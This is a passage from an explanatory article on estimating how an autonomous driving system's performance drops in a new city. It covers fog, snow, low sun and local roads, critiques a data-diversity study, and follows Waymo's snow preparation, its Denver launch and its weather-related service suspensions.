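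A fairer comparison would test one planner in both the source and target cities, first with the true map and road-user positions, then with the output of a camera system trained only in the source city. If the drop between cities is 10 points with true inputs and 25 with camera inputs, perception adds 15 points. Some of those 15 points could come from unfamiliar vehicles or junction shapes, which a camera system may also misread. nuPlan includes camera and lidar data for 128 of its hours, so a team could begin with recorded scenes, but a closed-loop version would need a simulator that redraws the images as the car moves.

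## Deciding what to collect, adapt and restrict before driving in the new region

For each condition in the new city, an engineer now needs two figures. One is the drop in the model's score there, and the other is exposure, the share of driving time the fleet will spend in that condition. The expected loss is the sum of their products:

expected loss = Σ exposure · drop

Exposure depends on the fleet's timetable as well as the climate. Fog that clears by 8:00 doesn't affect cars that start driving at 9:00. If the source city has the condition too, only the difference in exposure counts, as in the earlier sum for low sun. All the drops must be measured with the same metric, since points of mAP and metres of L2 error can't be added. The sum is also accurate only if drops add up when conditions overlap, which is doubtful, so a common combination such as low sun on a wet road should have its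 own row.

### One model in three invented cities

Suppose a model completes 90 of 100 test drives without help in its source city, which is dry, almost treeless and free of snow. The figures in the table are invented. Each city's column shows how much more exposure the city has than the source city, then the resulting loss in percentage points.

| Condition | Drop (points) | Foggy city | Snowy city | Tropical city |
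|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar roads and local driving | 8 | 100%: 8.0 | 100%: 8.0 | 100%: 8.0 |
| Dense fog | 30 | 1%: 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wet roads | 5 | 10%: 0.5 | 10%: 0.5 | 20%: 1.0 |
| Falling snow | 10 | 0 | 3%: 0.3 | 0 |
| Lying snow in clear air | 6 | 0 | 10%: 0.6 | 0 |
| Low sun | 6 | 5%: 0.3 | 10%: 0.6 | 0 |
| Tree canopy | 2 | 10%: 0.2 | 10%: 0.2 | 40%: 0.8 |
| Expected loss | | 9.3 | 10.2 | 9.8 |

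Dense fog causes by far the largest drop but adds only 0.3 points to the foggy city's loss, because the cars seldom drive in it. Even if the model failed every drive in dense fog, the loss would be 1% of 90, or 0.9 points. The new roads affect every kilometre and account for 78% to 86% of the loss in the three cities.

This ranking depends on the invented drop of 8 points for roads and local driving. If that drop were 1 point, appearance would cause a larger drop than they would in all three cities. A 25% error in the 8-point figure changes the total by 2 points, while doubling the hours of fog changes it by 0.3. A team should therefore measure the drop for roads and local driving first, which it can do cheaply by driving the new city for a few weeks in dry daylight with a safety driver.

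### Severe errors in rare hours

An average score can give a late stop at an empty junction the same weight as a missed pedestrian. A better measure of safety is the number of severe errors, meaning those that would have injured someone if a safety driver had not stepped in.

Suppose the fleet in the foggy city drives 10,000 hours a year, 100 of them in dense fog. If it makes one severe error every 1,000 hours in other conditions and one every five hours in dense fog, it makes about 10 severe errors a year outside dense fog and 20 in it. Dense fog then accounts for two-thirds of the severe errors, though it makes up only 1% of the driving. More generally, a condition that makes up a fraction w of driving hours accounts for more than half of the severe errors when its hourly error rate is over (1 − w)/w times the rate elsewhere, or 99 times when w is 1%.

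A rise of that size is plausible even though the PV-RCNN detector lost only 40% of its score in real dense fog, because a car can't stop in time once its detection range falls below its stopping distance. The car in the earlier fog example needs 31 metres to stop, but at a visibility of 100 metres its lidar doesn't detect a dark coat until it is 24 metres away.

The same calculation gives a speed limit that could be used instead of suspending service. With the same reaction time and braking, a car travelling at about 43 kilometres an hour can stop within 24 metres. When visibility is 50 metres and the lidar's range is 18 metres, the limit is about 37 kilometres an hour. These are upper limits because detection at the edge of a sensor's range is unreliable. Slow cars can also be hit from behind.

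### Unfamiliar images and missing information

More training data can't restore what the sensors failed to record. To find out how much of a performance drop more data can remove, a team can train a model on data from the condition that causes it, such as snow, and measure how much of the drop remains. In the matched Canadian snow recordings, about two-thirds remained. Reducing the rest may require better sensors, or the team may have to restrict driving in that condition.

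Recording locally captures the city's roads, drivers and appearance together, so it addresses the largest row in the invented table. A team can cover changes in sun angle and foliage with a few short visits instead of a full year of continuous driving, because the sun's path is known in advance and leaves come out at roughly the same time each year. Snow and fog are less predictable, so a car and crew have to stay in the city or be ready to travel at short notice.

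Borrowed recordings are most useful for weather that is hard to find in the target city when it is needed. The Kirkland recordings give some support for this, since the number of lidar points on a vehicle depended more on the weather than on the place. But the conditions in the recordings have to closely match those in the target city. Denver averages 57 inches (145 centimetres) of snow a year, according to The Colorado Sun, while Truckee, a test area in the Sierra Nevada, averages over 200 inches. A thousand hours of driving on mountain roads under deep snow may include few examples of a city street with half-melted snow in one lane.

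Repainted and simulated images come with labels and can show events that nobody could record in time. But *CityGen*'s repainting closed less than half of the detection gap, so it supplements local recordings rather than replacing them. A simulator contains only the effects its makers built in. It can help find the visibility at which a planner starts to fail, but real recordings have to confirm the result.

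In Mallak and Maalouf's tests, pretrained features improved driving more than any change to the training data. They suit a team that doesn't yet know which conditions will cause trouble, because the benefit isn't limited to one kind of weather. But the best ones may run too slowly to use in a car.

Adaptation while driving needs no labels and can respond to changes nobody predicted, but in Singapore it removed only 10% to 36% of the rise in L2 error. It complicates safety testing, because a car that adjusts its own network is no longer running the version engineers tested. A team would have to limit how far the network can change and restore the tested version if performance falls.

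Radar and sensor cleaning can preserve information that cameras and lidar would otherwise lose in bad weather. Both are expensive to add later, so a company has to decide whether to include them before it builds the fleet.

A team can use the same table to compare the expected gain from each choice. In the invented snowy city, snow accounts for a loss of 0.9 points. Snowy training data that recovered a third of that loss would gain 0.3 points, while local recordings that halved the loss from unfamiliar roads would gain 4 points. The team also needs a second comparison, based on severe errors, which might put snow first.

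### Data from several regions or more data from one

A team that buys or borrows recordings has to choose between variety and volume. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, July 2026) compared the two on a network that predicts how traffic will develop. For each of 50 moments, the network receives the position, velocity, heading and type of the car and its 20 nearest road users, but no images.

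One part of the network condenses the first 30 moments into a list of 512 numbers, and another part uses this list to predict the list for the last 20 moments. A slowly updated copy of the first part produces the actual list for those 20 moments. The "surprise score" is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual lists.

Jaiswal trained the network on about 63,000 scenarios from nuPlan, about 200,000 from the Argoverse 2 dataset, or a mixture of the two. The test used 24,988 other Argoverse 2 scenarios. According to the study, the Argoverse 2 recordings come from Miami and Austin.

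| Training data | Scenarios | Surprise score | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 63,000 | 0.273 ± 0.008 | 3 |
| Mixed | 63,000 | 0.228 ± 0.015 | 3 |
| Argoverse 2 | 200,000 | 0.264 | 1 |
| Mixed | 263,000 | 0.236 ± 0.009 | 3 |

With the same number of scenarios, the mixed data lowered the score by 16.5%. Jaiswal attributes this to geographic diversity, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of training on local data. The smaller mixed set was a random sample of the combined 263,000 scenarios, about 76% of which came from Argoverse 2, so roughly 48,000 of its 63,000 scenarios came from the same dataset as the test. The study also counts the nuPlan set as one geography, although it covers four cities in two countries.

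The network trained only on Argoverse 2 is a better comparison because it had local data without the variety. It did worse than the network trained on the smaller mixed set, despite having three times as many scenarios. But its training became unstable after about 30 passes through the data, and Jaiswal ran it only once and doesn't treat the result as robust. Several stable runs with 63,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios would be more informative.

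Another weakness of the surprise score is that each network is scored against its own internal description of a scene. A network that described every scene with the same 512 numbers would score a perfect zero and be useless. Jaiswal leaves tests on detection, planning and sensor data to later work, so the study provides no evidence about light, weather or plants. It does support sampling traffic from the target region before buying much more from the source region, because adding 200,000 scenarios to the smaller mixed set brought no improvement.

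### Waymo's preparation for snow

Waymo's move from warm cities to Denver combined several of these choices. Most of what is known about its preparation comes from the company. In July 2025, a Waymo representative acknowledged that the company had not yet validated driverless operation in falling snow or with snow on the ground (The Denver Gazette, 2025).

Waymo announced in the 2 September edition of *From the road* (2025) that it would bring two types of car to Denver that autumn. The newer type carried its sixth-generation system, designed for harsher climates. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* reports tens of thousands of miles of experience in snow, in places including upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. The company named the same three areas as preparation for Minneapolis, where it was starting to drive, in the 20 November edition of *From the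 road* (2025).

Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, and an automatic system with heating elements keeps the sensors clean. Waymo describes software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when grip is low. The cars also share information about road conditions with the rest of the local fleet.

On closed courses, Waymo's engineers make the cars lose traction on ice, which they couldn't safely do in traffic. Simulation covers rarer cases, such as a snowy street in New Orleans, and lets work continue in summer. These methods cover hazards that a winter of road testing might miss, but Waymo's account doesn't include detection scores, failure rates or stopping distances in snow.

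We can't estimate the missing crash rate from the mileage either. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 270 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That means human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes (841/0.82), or one every 263,000 miles.

If a car drives n miles without an injury crash, its true injury-crash rate could still be as high as about 3/n per mile, at 95% confidence. Waymo would need about 790,000 miles in snow without an injury crash to show that its rate there was below that benchmark, or about 395,000 if people crash twice as often in snow. "Tens of thousands" is well short of either figure. A crash-free record on supervised drives would also partly reflect the supervising driver's skill.

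The 82% reduction doesn't fill the gap. It comes from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, where snow is rare or absent.

### Denver's warm winter and first public rides

In its first months in Denver, Waymo had about a dozen cars mapping the city with employees in the driver's seat. They got little practice in snow because the winter was the city's hottest and driest in nearly a century, according to Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* (March 2026).

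State records show that the winter was more unusual for its warmth than for its dryness. Colorado Climate Center's *Water Year 2026 In Review* lists Colorado's warmest winter since records began in 1895 and its lowest snowpack on record. December and January were each only the 34th driest in 131 years, and February the 37th. Denver's figures may differ, but a warm winter can leave little snow for testing even when precipitation is not far below normal.

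In a statement quoted by Fish in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, Waymo argued that its cars could learn from snow elsewhere because lessons from one vehicle benefit the whole fleet, and gave snowstorms in Minneapolis as an example. This argument is reasonable for sensor problems such as flakes near the lidar, but less convincing for how Denver ploughs its side streets or how its drivers share roads narrowed by snowbanks.

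Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, told Westword that automated cars struggle with uneven ploughing and partly covered roads, and that even advanced sensors can barely detect black ice. She was describing automated cars in general and had not tested Waymo's. In January, The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that it was still unclear how Waymo's cars would handle ice and snow (*Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?*, 2026).

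In March, Waymo released videos of its cars driving in snow in Denver and five other cities. The company chose which drives to publish, so the videos show that the cars can complete certain drives but not how often they fail.

The 8 July edition of Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that driverless operation in Denver would begin soon, initially for employees. Public rides for selected users of the company's app followed on 1 September (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). Driverless operation therefore began in summer, after a winter with little snow.

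TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* says Denver is the first city with real snowfall where Waymo has offered commercial service. Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, gets less than five inches of snow a year. Waymo did not say whether the Denver cars would drive in snow, though it has said its cars are designed to stop safely when conditions deteriorate.

Denver usually has its first accumulating snow around 19 October, but that autumn it still had no measurable snow on 2 December, according to *Two West Waves Bring Heavy Snow to the Mountains* (Lockley, 2026). Even a perfect record over the first three months of public rides would therefore not show how well the cars drive in snow.

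Winter weather arrived the next day, 3 December, when the Federal Aviation Administration temporarily held flights at Denver's airport, according to KOAA's *Ground stop at DIA lifted amid winter storm* (2026). 星島日報's *科羅拉多州冬季風暴 部分地區積雪8至12吋* (2026) reports that a larger storm on 6 December left 8 to 12 inches of snow in parts of Colorado and covered roads around Denver.

There seems to be no public account yet of what Waymo's cars did in either storm. The most useful figures would be driverless miles on snow-covered roads, hours of suspended service, how often cars stopped or needed remote help, and how long snow blocked their sensors. Without knowing how long service was suspended, a reader couldn't tell whether a low crash count meant that the cars drove well or that they stayed in the depot.

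### When to suspend service

A company can still meet weather its cars cannot handle in a city it has served for years, as Waymo did in San Francisco. It suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November 2026 during heavy rain and local flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Several cars had failed to get through flooded streets and had caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

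Hours of rain would have been a poor guide to the risk from flooding. Floodwater hides the road surface and how deep the water is, and it can close a street that was passable an hour earlier. An estimate that treats errors per mile as independent also misses that a flood affects many cars at once, and that each stranded car makes it harder for other cars and emergency vehicles to get past.

Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service because a storm was forecast, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). It had also paused its Dallas service in May, three months after launch. KERA News' *Waymo pauses robotaxi service in Dallas amid weather, safety concerns* (2026) cites severe weather and concerns about freeways. These pauses are evidence that Waymo restricts its service in bad weather, but they don't show whether it does so early enough.

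Suspending service in advance avoids stranded cars but cancels rides when the forecast is wrong. In the invented foggy city, suppose the company suspends service for 150 hours a year, 80 of which turn out to have dense fog. Severe errors fall from about 30 a year to 14, and the company loses 1.5% of its driving hours. Four of the remaining errors happen in the 20 foggy hours the forecasts missed.

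Cars on the road during those 20 hours have to detect the fog themselves. They need a measured limit, such as the distance at which the lidar still picks up dark objects, and a safe place to stop before conditions worsen. Stopping in a traffic lane in dense fog could be more dangerous than continuing slowly.

In the European Union, a company has to set such limits before it gets approval. According to TNW, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 includes environmental restrictions in a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. At the edge of that domain, the car has to carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre" that leaves it in a stable, low-risk state. Waymo plans to run a service in Munich by late 2027, so it will need to define its snow limits there, even if it decides case by case in Denver.

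### Common mistakes in an estimate

Four mistakes can make a new city look much easier or harder than it is. Each leaves a sign in the test report.

| Mistake | Sign in the report | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Validating in one season | All test dates are within a few months | Add short visits for low sun, bare trees and full leaf |
| Treating a mild winter as proof | It gives months of testing but not hours of snow | Count hours of falling and lying snow separately |
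| Testing only severe synthetic weather | It gives a severity level but no visibility in metres | Test several visibilities that match the weather records |
| Mixing night into a city comparison | The source recordings are all by day, but some target recordings are at night | Compare the cities in daylight, then measure night separately |

A mild winter can provide very little evidence about driving in snow. If a team drives for 30 hours in snow without a severe error, the true rate of such errors in snow could still be as high as one every 10 hours. Driving more hours in dry conditions doesn't lower that figure.

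Testing only in severe synthetic fog can lead a team to greatly overestimate the performance loss from fog. Suppose visibility is below 1 kilometre for 5% of driving time, including 1% when it is below 100 metres. A team that measured a 60-point drop at the heaviest setting might apply it to all foggy hours and expect an average loss of 0.05 × 60, or 3 points. If the real drops are 5 points in the lighter fog and 30 in the denser fog, the average loss is 0.04 × 5 + 0.01 × 30, or 0.5 points.

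A team can count darkness twice if it includes night drives when comparing cities. Suppose 40% of the target recordings are from night drives, all the source recordings are from daytime, and the model scores 20 points lower in the dark. Darkness then adds 8 points to the measured difference between the cities. If the team records that whole difference under "unfamiliar roads and local driving" and also lists night separately, it will overestimate the total loss and might spend its budget on recording more streets when it needs more night recordings.
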